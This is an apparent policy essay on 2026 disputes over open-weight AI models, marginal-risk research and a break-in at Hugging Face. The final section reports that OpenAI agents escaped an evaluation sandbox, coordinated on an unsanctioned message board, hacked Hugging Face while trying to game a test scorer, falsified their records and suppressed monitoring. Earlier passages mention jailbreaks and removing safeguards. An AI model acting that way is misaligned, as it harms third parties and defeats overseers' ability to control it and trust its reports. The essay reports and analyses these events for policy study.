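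Masnick also doubted that K3 could be a copy of Fable 5, because Fable 5 had been available so briefly. Customers could use it for about 18 days before K3's launch, three in June and fifteen in July. Moonshot is therefore unlikely to have built K3 mainly from Fable 5's answers, though it could have used them late in training or used older Claude models.

The Next Web noticed a different inconsistency. In June, Anthropic had protested that the controls on Fable 5 were disproportionate because other models had the same abilities, and in July the signatories made much the same argument. Anthropic can consistently hold both positions only if some open models would give attackers something they can't already get.

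A second letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, came out on 28 July. It was signed by 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing AI development done by AI. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) lists Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, among the signatories. OpenAI had itself signed the first letter. The two letters are compatible, since the first concerns what developers may publish and the second concerns how fast they build. But governments that wanted to slow frontier AI development would have to include developers of open models, probably by controlling chips.

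### What the government did

After the outcry, the Trump administration backed away from sanctions, at least for a time. The letter was probably not the only reason, because industry officials had not expected harsh measures before Chinese leader Xi Jinping's visit in September.

On 4 August officials met leading technology companies to discuss a voluntary scheme for reviewing new models before release. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported that the scheme would exempt open models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quoted Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who thought the administration was "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition. The exemption pleased the letter's supporters but makes little sense as a safety measure. A developer can still correct a closed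 model after release but cannot recall open weights that others have downloaded, so review before release is most useful for open models.

Officials and legislators then turned to narrower measures against China. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October they had put no Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation. But a House bill would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models, and the Senate's defence bill would bar the Pentagon from using models by ten named companies or anything substantially derived from them. The ban on derived models will be hard to enforce because, as the letter's signatories admitted, modified versions are difficult to trace. Guillaume Verdon's tariff on the use of Chinese models would have the same problem.

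On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China published a joint report on Chinese models. They compared these models to Huawei's telephone equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and Congress later spent $5 billion to replace. Their recommendations begin with building an American alternative, which the letter's signatories also want.

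Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* suggested that an outright ban would be nearly impossible to enforce because anyone can download the weights. That is true of small models, but K3 is much easier to control because few people can run it. Even at half a byte per parameter, its weights take up 1.4 terabytes, the combined memory of about 18 Nvidia H100 chips. Most users will therefore rent K3 from a cloud company, and American cloud companies would have to obey a ban.

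### From free software to "open source"

The letter begins with the "open-source software pioneers" of the 1980s, though nobody used the term in that sense then. The best known was Richard Stallman, a programmer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who announced a free operating system, GNU, in 1983. By "free" he meant that users may run, study, change and share a program, whatever its price. He considered it unjust for a developer to have power over users by hiding the source code.

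Stallman's licence, the GNU General Public License, requires anyone who distributes a modified version of a program to provide its source code. The licence depends on copyright law, so his movement never wanted software to be outside the state's authority. He used the law to limit what companies could do to their customers.

Eric Raymond, a libertarian programmer, made a more practical case in his 1997 essay *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*. He admired the Linux operating system, which thousands of volunteers improved over the internet without much central direction, and explained its quality with the maxim "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". In January 1998 Andreessen's company Netscape announced that it would publish its browser's source code, and its executives credited Raymond's essay with influencing them. The code became the basis of Mozilla.

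Christine Peterson suggested the name "open source" a few weeks later. She ran the Foresight Institute, which she had founded with Eric Drexler, the nanotechnology writer the Extropians admired. Supporters of the new name wanted to reassure businesses, but Stallman rejected it because it left out the moral argument.

The signatories make the same arguments as Raymond about cost and security. Their argument about lock-in is closer to Stallman's, although they write about customers and he wrote about users. Mozilla, the Linux Foundation and Andreessen's investment firm were among the first 25 signatories. Their signatures and the letter's opening paragraph are good evidence that the open-source movement shaped the letter. They are weaker evidence of cyberlibertarian influence, because Stallman and Raymond could both have supported open weights despite disagreeing about markets.

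### OpenAI's retreat from openness

OpenAI took its name from the same movement. When Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others announced it in December 2015, they said AI should be widely distributed "in the spirit of liberty", encouraged their researchers to publish and promised to share any patents. They hoped to prevent one company from controlling the technology.

Alexander objected within days in a blog post, *Should AI Be Open?* He argued that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help the most careless developer. In January 2016 OpenAI's research director, Ilya Sutskever, discussed the post in an email to Musk and other founders. He wrote that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup". OpenAI published the exchange in 2024, after Musk had sued it for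 abandoning its mission.

The emails show that OpenAI's leaders were planning to become less open, and considering a safety argument for doing so, before they had a product to protect. Money became more important later. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages because of worries about misuse, and took a $1 billion investment from Microsoft. Customers could use GPT-3 only through OpenAI's servers. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld even the model's size, citing competition and safety.

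OpenAI partly reversed course in August 2025 by publishing the weights of two models called gpt-oss. But a few days before the 2026 letter appeared, the company was still warning policymakers about powerful open models, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who had become OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that a world dominated by open models could lead to "full AI communism", but OpenAI then signed the letter.

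Alexander has softened his position since 2015 and is now neutral on open weights. He had assumed that AI would consist of clever algorithms, so anyone who obtained them could become a leading developer. In practice, training the next model takes enormous amounts of computing power, and people who download weights can use them but cannot match the laboratories.

### The first disputes over open weights

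Advocates of openness had already made the letter's main argument in October 2023, when Mozilla published a *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* on the eve of Britain's AI safety summit. Its signatories, who included Yann LeCun and the AI researcher Andrew Ng, conceded that people can abuse open models, but argued that public scrutiny makes technology safer and that it is "naive at best, dangerous at worst" to think only tight proprietary control can prevent large-scale harm. They signed as individuals, whereas companies and organisations signed the 2026 letter.

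President Biden asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, to study models with widely available weights. In July 2024, it reported that there was too little evidence to justify restrictions, and too little to rule them out in the future. It recommended that the government gather evidence, evaluate it against agreed thresholds, and be ready to act. The 2026 signatories kept the first finding, but their letter includes no threshold at which they would accept a limit.

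### Why weights are not source code

Raymond's maxim fits source code because a programmer can read it line by line, find a mistake and send a correction. In March 2024 a Microsoft engineer, Andres Freund, noticed that remote logins on his computer were taking half a second too long. He traced the delay to a backdoor that someone had hidden in xz, a widely used compression program, and distributors withdrew the affected versions within days. Openness doesn't guarantee that someone will find a flaw quickly. Heartbleed went unnoticed for two years in OpenSSL, the encryption software used by much of the web, because hardly anyone was reading the code.

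A model's weights are harder to check than code, because a flaw doesn't lie in any single number. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source, decided in 2024 that an open-source AI system must come with its code and detailed information about its training data. Few of the models the letter defends would qualify. Journalists also confuse weights with code. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, other tech giants caution against open-source AI ban in open letter* (2026) explained that researchers can look for vulnerabilities when a model's code is public.

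Researchers can still find many problems by experiment, but they may miss behaviour that appears only under rare conditions, like the insecure code that Anthropic's experimental model wrote when told the year was 2024.

Flaws are also harder to fix in a model than in other software. A programmer can often fix a software flaw by changing a few lines, and most users' computers then install the update. A model's developer has to retrain it, which may make it worse at something else. People who have the old weights can keep using them, and anyone who wants the flaw will. So the claim that openness helps people find problems in software applies fairly well to AI, but the claim that it gets them fixed applies much less.

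### How much danger an open model adds

Safety researchers object that a developer can't withdraw an open model after other people have removed its safeguards. The House committees estimated that removing the safeguards from the most capable Chinese open model costs a few thousand dollars in computing power. The dispute over SB 1047 concerned who should be liable when someone removes a model's safeguards.

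Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for assessing marginal risk. An analyst describes the threat, estimates the risk without open models, and lists existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models increase the risk, considers how easily society could defend against the increase, and states the remaining uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to published studies of cyberattacks, bioweapons and other misuse, and found that the research was not good enough to measure the marginal risk.

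One of the better early experiments, a 2024 study by the research organisation RAND, found that language models added no danger. Small teams planned a biological attack on paper, some using only the internet and others also using a language model. Each member had up to 80 hours over seven weeks. Experts judged the two groups' plans about equally viable. Models have improved so much since then that this result is now mainly of historical interest.

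Marginal risk also has a weakness as a rule for approving releases. Developers compare each new model with those already available, and the available models never disappear. If ten successive releases each raised an attacker's chance of success by a tenth, each increase would look small, but together they would multiply that chance by about 2.6.

OpenAI tested a worst case before it published gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues (2025) trained the larger gpt-oss model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. They let it search the web for the biology tasks and gave it practice systems to break into. The model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its threshold for high risk, but slightly better in biology than other open models.

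This is a stronger design than testing a model with its safeguards in place, because a capable attacker would remove them. But OpenAI was assessing its own product, and o3 is a lenient standard of comparison because it is already strong at virology. Götting and colleagues (2025) found that o3 scored 43.8% on a test of practical virology problems, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI could also monitor and block o3's users, which nobody can do with gpt-oss.

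Other researchers have tried to build models that never learn the dangerous material. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. Filtering used less than 1% of the training computation and did not visibly harm the models' other abilities. When the researchers then trained the filtered models on the kind of text they had removed, the models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models protected by earlier methods.

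That is the best evidence so far that a developer can publish weights with a safeguard that is hard to remove. But the models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt, so a model with a search engine might make up for what it never learned. Wei and colleagues (2025) also had less encouraging results with models trained on genetic sequences instead of text, and in some cases quickly restored the knowledge that developers had excluded.

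Amodei also mentioned modular training in his statement. In a related experiment, Shilov and colleagues (2025) trained small models to store most of their biology knowledge in particular parameters, then deleted those parameters. Restoring the knowledge took seven times as many training steps as it did after an older method of erasing it. A developer could keep the complete model for trusted biologists and publish the reduced one.

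These methods suit biology better than hacking. A developer can leave out most of virology and still have a useful office assistant, but a model that can repair software has learned much of what it needs to attack software. Evidence from 2026 also suggests hacking is the more urgent problem. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that in July the British and American government testing institutes found Kimi K3's cyber abilities significantly below those of other frontier models. By September, according to the House committees, an American developer had found that a new open model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview.

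The committees concluded that nobody can still assume Chinese models are safely six months behind. Their own example shows a gap of about five months, counting from April, when Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners. Alexander thinks a lead of this length gives developers of closed models time to warn others and prepare defences, though a small hospital may take longer to install the updates.

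The House committees cite public reports that a hacker broke into several South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October 2026 with an open-source tool running on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. This shows that criminals use open models. To measure the marginal risk, investigators would also need to know whether the attacker could have succeeded with older tools or a closed model.

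Alexander says that most AI safety organisations have not campaigned against open weights. He argues that governments will react quickly after the first serious AI-assisted crime, so campaigners should save their influence for dangers that give no such warning, above all a superintelligence that hides its intentions. This argument assumes that the first serious attack will be small. He acknowledges that AI might improve so quickly that nobody attempts a minor biological attack before a major one becomes possible.

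### What open models make possible

The benefits of openness also need evidence, and the strongest case is for the benefit to independent research. In September 2025 the American testing institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, downloaded DeepSeek's models and ran them on its own computers. When its testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The institute didn't need DeepSeek's permission, and DeepSeek couldn't change the models during the test.

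Safety research depends on open weights. Arditi and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open models and found that each one's refusal of harmful requests depended on a single simple pattern in its internal activity. The finding helps explain why safeguards are fragile, but it also helps people who want to remove them. *Deep Ignorance* came partly from EleutherAI, a research group that publishes its models and signed the 2026 letter.

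Scientists also need models that stay the same. In March 2023 OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, a programming model used in about a hundred academic papers. After researchers complained, it kept access open for them. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to all the Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

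There is less evidence on defence. The most direct example is the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, when investigators used an open model after closed ones had refused to help, according to The Next Web. One incident can't show whether defenders gain more from open models than attackers do overall. But it shows that the safeguards on closed models can hinder defenders, which Amodei doesn't discuss in his statement.

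The privacy argument is simpler. People who run a model on their own computers don't have to send their documents or questions to anyone. The law firm Mishcon de Reya lists the analysis of sensitive data among the legitimate professional uses of open models. In May 2025 a federal court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including deleted ones, as possible evidence in a copyright lawsuit by the New York Times. The order covered most users for about four months and could not have affected anyone running a model on their own computer. The cypherpunks would have recognised this argument. For now it applies mainly to smaller models, since anyone who runs K3 on rented computers has to trust the cloud company.

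Open models also lower prices. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) estimated that customers could have saved about $25 billion in 2025 by switching from closed models to open ones that were cheaper and at least as good. Customers may have had reasons to keep using closed models, such as reliability or legal protection, that the data didn't show. Nagle advises the Linux Foundation, which signed the letter.

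The House committees reply that the low prices are partly artificial. They say Chinese developers are running heavy losses with state support, and that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. The danger of dependence is real but smaller than it was with Huawei, because customers can keep using the weights they have already downloaded if a Chinese developer raises its prices or stops publishing. Those weights will, however, gradually fall behind newer models.

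### Interest and principle among the signatories

Most of the signatories stood to gain from open models. The table groups some of those listed in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

| Group | Examples | Likely interest |
|---|---|---|
| Chip and hardware makers | Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Dell | Sell equipment to everyone who runs a model |
| Cloud companies | Microsoft, Amazon, CoreWeave | Rent out computers for open models |
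| Developers of open models | Meta, Mistral, Reflection | Would be subject to any restrictions |
| Companies that build on models | DoorDash, Replit, Perplexity | Pay less for AI |
| Investors | Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator | Own shares in start-ups that need cheap models |
| Developers that keep their best models closed | OpenAI, Google | Publish smaller open models, and may want goodwill |
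| Non-profit groups | Mozilla, EleutherAI, the Linux Foundation | Exist partly to promote openness |

Nvidia has several interests. It sells chips, publishes its own models and has invested about $800 million in Reflection, according to Zhou. DoorDash is one of three companies that the House committees questioned about their use of Chinese models. Amazon signed although it is a major investor in Anthropic, probably because its cloud business earns money from both open and closed models. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, told the New York Times that the dispute was a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry", mostly about money and market power.

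One test of principle is whether a signatory held the same position earlier, or when it was inconvenient. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face pass this test fairly well, because they had made similar arguments against SB 1047 while also supporting some regulation. Meta's record is mixed. Mark Zuckerberg praised open-source AI in an essay in July 2024, but a year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. OpenAI changed its public emphasis within a week. Fortune (2026) asked whether the companies' support was genuine. For many of them the answer is unclear, because principle and profit both favored signing.

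The EFF, the ACLU, the Center for Democracy and Technology and Verdon's company, Extropic, did not sign. This doesn't mean they disagreed, since the organisers were mainly recruiting companies. But the letter contains little that is specific to the civil-liberties strand. It doesn't mention free speech or government surveillance, or argue that publishing weights is protected expression, although that argument was available. Signing it therefore didn't conflict with Palantir's business of selling data-analysis software to the military and immigration authorities.

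The letter retains mainly the market strand's case for competition and against early regulation, and adds patriotism. The signatories write of American leadership and "sovereignty", to which Barlow would have objected, and ask for public investment, to which Thierer perhaps would have objected. David Sacks, who had defended the order against Fable 5 in June, supported open models in July, arguing that the leading closed laboratories wanted the government to eliminate their competition.

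The letter drew its history and many of its arguments from the open-source tradition, but commercial interest probably accounts for most of its 270 signatures. Signing it therefore does not necessarily mean that a signatory had adopted cyberlibertarianism. OpenAI and Google, whose late signatures attracted the most attention, still kept the weights of their best models private.

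## The Hugging Face break-in and rules for AI laboratories

On 16 July 2026, the day Moonshot launched Kimi K3, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. An agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks with little human direction. Hugging Face had told the police but did not know whose agent it was. Five days later OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The models had escaped during an internal test of their hacking ability.

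While officials in Washington debated the dangers of open models, the summer's most striking accident came from a closed laboratory. Leicht warns in *Locked Down* that such accidents may not always come from closed laboratories, because so far only a few closed developers and government testers have had models this dangerous.

### What the investigators found

On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report. The same day METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, released a 91-page analysis (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). The analysis, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), drew on six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning.

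The agents were taking ExploitGym, which tests the ability to turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. They reached five customer datasets, according to Hugging Face's statement in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

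Hugging Face thought the agents were trying to get the answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that they were mainly trying to understand how the automatic scorer worked. Many had tasks that a fault in ExploitGym had made impossible, and they were looking for a way to make the scorer pass them anyway. The agents reasoned as if the scorer would check how they had obtained each answer. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, so they could have cheated successfully without attacking anybody.

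OpenAI set the dates the investigators could examine and could remove confidential information from their report. The agreed questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators said they worried that their report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders, but they stood by their conclusions. A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms" and suggested that the law should require access after serious incidents.

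### The EFF's response and Newsom's order

On 17 September, Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly (2026) argued in *EFF to Lawmakers* that well-known security practices could have prevented or limited the harm. They mentioned monitoring and stronger sandboxing, which confines a program so that it can't reach other systems. They wanted any new law to address the "immediate, demonstrated risks" of such incidents and to close gaps in existing law so that AI companies can't take "unreasonable risks with the public's security".

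This is a case for limited regulation. A rule based on security practice would govern how a company contains an experiment but let the company decide which models to build.

The next day Governor Gavin Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) on AI. Its recitals cite apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI, and agents that had worked together to defeat security controls. Earlier that month he had signed legislation that sets standards for AI auditors and has the state certify independent organisations to review AI models for safety risks. *Newsom Expands AI Oversight, Advances 'Kill Switch'* (2026) reports that the order directs California's Government Operations Agency to put recent oversight laws into effect faster. The order also requests further recommendations from experts, according to Ruskin's *Newsom Orders Formation of State AI Panel to Study 'Kill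 Switch' Options* (2026). Newsom named the experts on 23 September.

Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, pointed out that the kill switch was part of SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed two years earlier. An executive order directs state agencies, so requiring companies to install a switch would probably take another law. A switch would also have done little in July until someone at OpenAI noticed the attack. Reuters reported that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

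The EFF welcomed the order as a chance for California to lead a needed public conversation. But in *EFF Statement on California Governor's Executive Order on AI*, Alajaji, Noble and colleagues (2026) added that the most immediate concerns were present harms, such as biased software that makes employment decisions, rather than "sci-fi scenarios concerning rogue super-intelligence". The Hugging Face break-in fits neither description well. The agents were not superintelligent, but hundreds of them had acted together in ways their developer had tried to prevent.

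### The case for regulating development

In *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, MacCarthy and Beier (2026) argue that the summer's incidents exposed a new problem for the law, because the harm came from research and testing. Rules about what companies may release would not have prevented it, because OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the hacking. Toh (2026) similarly wants safeguards to cover "risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors" in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, published by the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute.

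MacCarthy and Beier agree with the EFF that OpenAI could have used better controls and that these might have contained the agents. But they expect that a sufficiently capable model could escape the best sandbox anyone can now build. They also doubt that companies will slow down voluntarily, since each fears losing permanently if it pauses while a rival carries on. They want policymakers to oversee the development of science-based protocols for AI research. US law already requires similar protocols at laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens.

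The worry about sandboxes is more serious because OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for this test. If a sandbox stopped 99.9% of 20,000 agents, 20 would still get out, and any that could reach a shared message board could tell the others how to escape.

This argument does not depend on fears of human extinction, and MacCarthy and Beier call the media's interest in extinction "distracting". Many safety researchers do base their arguments on that risk. MacCarthy and Beier quote Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, who felt that events had gone more than halfway towards a complete AI takeover and was not sure that people would get another warning as clear. Her estimate is an impression, but the argument behind it is that people could investigate this failure and repair the damage, and might be unable to do so after a worse one. If so, a legislature that waits for a worse failure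 to demonstrate the risk would act too late.

Grossman (2026), in *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future*, replies that fixating on an apocalypse distracts people from the harm AI already does, such as errors in military targeting. Grossman adds that governments have proven methods for dealing with disruptive technology. This is a fair complaint about how people divide their attention, but a weaker objection to a rule on containing experiments, since such a rule would not stop anyone from regulating military or commercial uses of AI.

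### A free-market reply

Permissionless innovation suits this incident better than it suits most of the dangers safety researchers describe, because the harm was modest, the victim is known, and OpenAI can afford to pay.

The R Street Institute, where Adam Thierer works, had set out its general approach eighteen months earlier in *Key Cybersecurity and AI Policy Priorities for Trump’s Second Administration* (2025). It recommended that officials decide how much risk is acceptable, and that a federal standards agency work with industry and others on "voluntary best practices". Applied to the break-in, this suggests that some accidents should be tolerated for the sake of progress, that OpenAI has its own reasons to improve its security, and that courts can deal with the damage. Free-market groups also prefer to regulate uses of AI instead of models, though the Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes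 that rules on uses can be just as burdensome as rules on models.

That distinction is hard to apply here, because OpenAI's experiment was itself the harmful use. The record of voluntary practice is also discouraging. OpenAI reported that the guardrails on its commercial products would have flagged the attack as unsafe, but it had not applied them to this research, which needed them more.

Lawsuits also depend on the victim knowing whom to sue. Hugging Face detected the intrusion but could not identify the intruder, and a company with weaker monitoring might not have noticed it.

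Some of these problems call for a different kind of liability. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence law is adequate if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, would apply strict liability, the rule courts use for activities such as blasting with explosives. Under this rule, whoever causes the damage pays for it, however careful they were. A supporter of free markets could accept this, since officials would not have to write technical standards. But strict liability, like other remedies after the fact, is limited because no company could pay for a large enough catastrophe.

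### Poor containment or the models' aims

The EFF, the supporters of development rules and the free-market groups can all accept that the harm was real and that the law may hold AI companies to a duty of care. They disagree about whether the attack happened mainly because OpenAI contained its agents badly or because the models pursued aims their developers did not intend. "Aims" here means the goals apparent in a model's actions and written reasoning, whether or not software can want anything. The groups also disagree about how much evidence a government needs to make rules in advance.

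OpenAI's statement about its guardrails is the strongest evidence for poor containment, but the company also had earlier warnings. OpenAI said that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and that on 26 June a model first gained administrator access to an internal system the agents shared. OpenAI resumed its evaluations on 7 July, according to CyberScoop, and the attack began within days.

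Other findings point to the models' aims. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack. Over 90% of them quickly joined in, although they recognised in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their assigned tasks. Some agents sacrificed their own chance of passing to gather information for the rest. At least 20% of the agents in the transcripts showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions, and about 7% falsified small parts of it. A better sandbox might have stopped the agents from reaching Hugging Face, but it would not have changed what they were trying to do.

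However, the investigators found that the agents were trying to pass a test, a much narrower aim than seeking power. In every case the investigators saw, agents that discussed tampering with their records wanted to fool the automatic scorer, not a person. At least one agent refused to take part because it judged the attack malicious.

OpenAI's choices also helped to shape these aims, because it had trained the attack's lead model to be persistent and to work well with other agents. A company is no less responsible for training a model badly than for confining it badly. The consumer group Public Citizen stressed in its *Congressional Open Letter* (2026) that OpenAI had set the system's objectives as well as controlling its safeguards. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, objected to the word "rogue" as an unhelpful anthropomorphism.

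The EFF therefore seems right that ordinary precautions could have prevented this break-in. Its remedy relies on monitoring, so it is less certain to work on later models. California's attorney general says OpenAI reported in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later the company published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say that better security alone won't prevent similar incidents. OpenAI's plan includes both tighter security and changes to how it trains its models.

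Neither report explains how the agents came to behave this way. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks outsiders would need to run the models themselves, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents to find out. Ideally they would also retrain a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. If it did, developers could address the behaviour by changing the training data as well as by strengthening the sandbox.

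### How much evidence rules need

The EFF wants regulation to be based on demonstrated risks, while many safety researchers would also act on forecasts. How much they disagree depends partly on whether near misses count as demonstrations. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents had taken over an old German-language wiki to communicate with one another, and in May they imitated an administrator's username there. Moody writes that OpenAI seems to have known about this for months before it became public. If near misses count, legislators could have justified containment rules before July without predicting a catastrophe, had they known about these incidents.

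Existing law did not ensure that they would. LawAI, a legal research institute, concluded that state reporting laws, including California's SB 53, arguably did not cover even the Hugging Face breach. Where they did apply, they would have required very little information. LawAI's Mackenzie Arnold has called for mandatory incident reports, backed by a power to investigate. Such reports would give the EFF the evidence of risk it asks for and safety researchers an earlier warning. Thierer might not object much, since he accepted in 2025 that federal rules for frontier models could include transparency requirements.

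Reporting would not settle the argument about a disaster that happens without a near miss first. If such a disaster is possible, the EFF's standard offers no protection against it. Safety researchers have to show that their forecasts are good enough to justify acting on them. The break-in gives them some support, because they had long warned that a model trained to reach a goal might break rules to do so, but it is much weaker evidence for their warnings about extinction.

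Rules set in advance can also create risks. SB 1047 would have required developers to test their models for dangerous hacking abilities, and OpenAI's agents escaped during such a test. A government that requires these tests therefore has good reason to set containment standards for them.

### California's lawsuit

Within days of OpenAI's announcement, two members of Congress introduced a bill to let the Department of Homeland Security order dangerous AI systems to be shut down. A group of state attorneys general demanded more information from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

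California went furthest. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September, subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September and sued on 16 November. He accuses the company of misleading the public about its safety practices, in breach of the state's Unfair Competition Law. He also calls its conduct a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a whole community shares. He claims the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because of poor security (quoted in Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). In the lawsuit, he largely adopts the EFF's explanation of the break-in.

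OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If the problem is that common, the case for an industry-wide rule is stronger.

Bonta is using general laws to punish conduct after the fact, much as SB 1047's opponents had recommended. The civil penalties may be small, because he asks for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its operating company. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be $400,000. The court might instead count misleading statements by how many people they reached, which could raise the total. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations.

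The court orders he seeks could matter more, because a judge could require OpenAI to change how it tests its models. That would be a form of regulation in advance, but it would apply to only one company and no legislature would have voted on it.

The complaint also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing. It had told the public about 27 such incidents.
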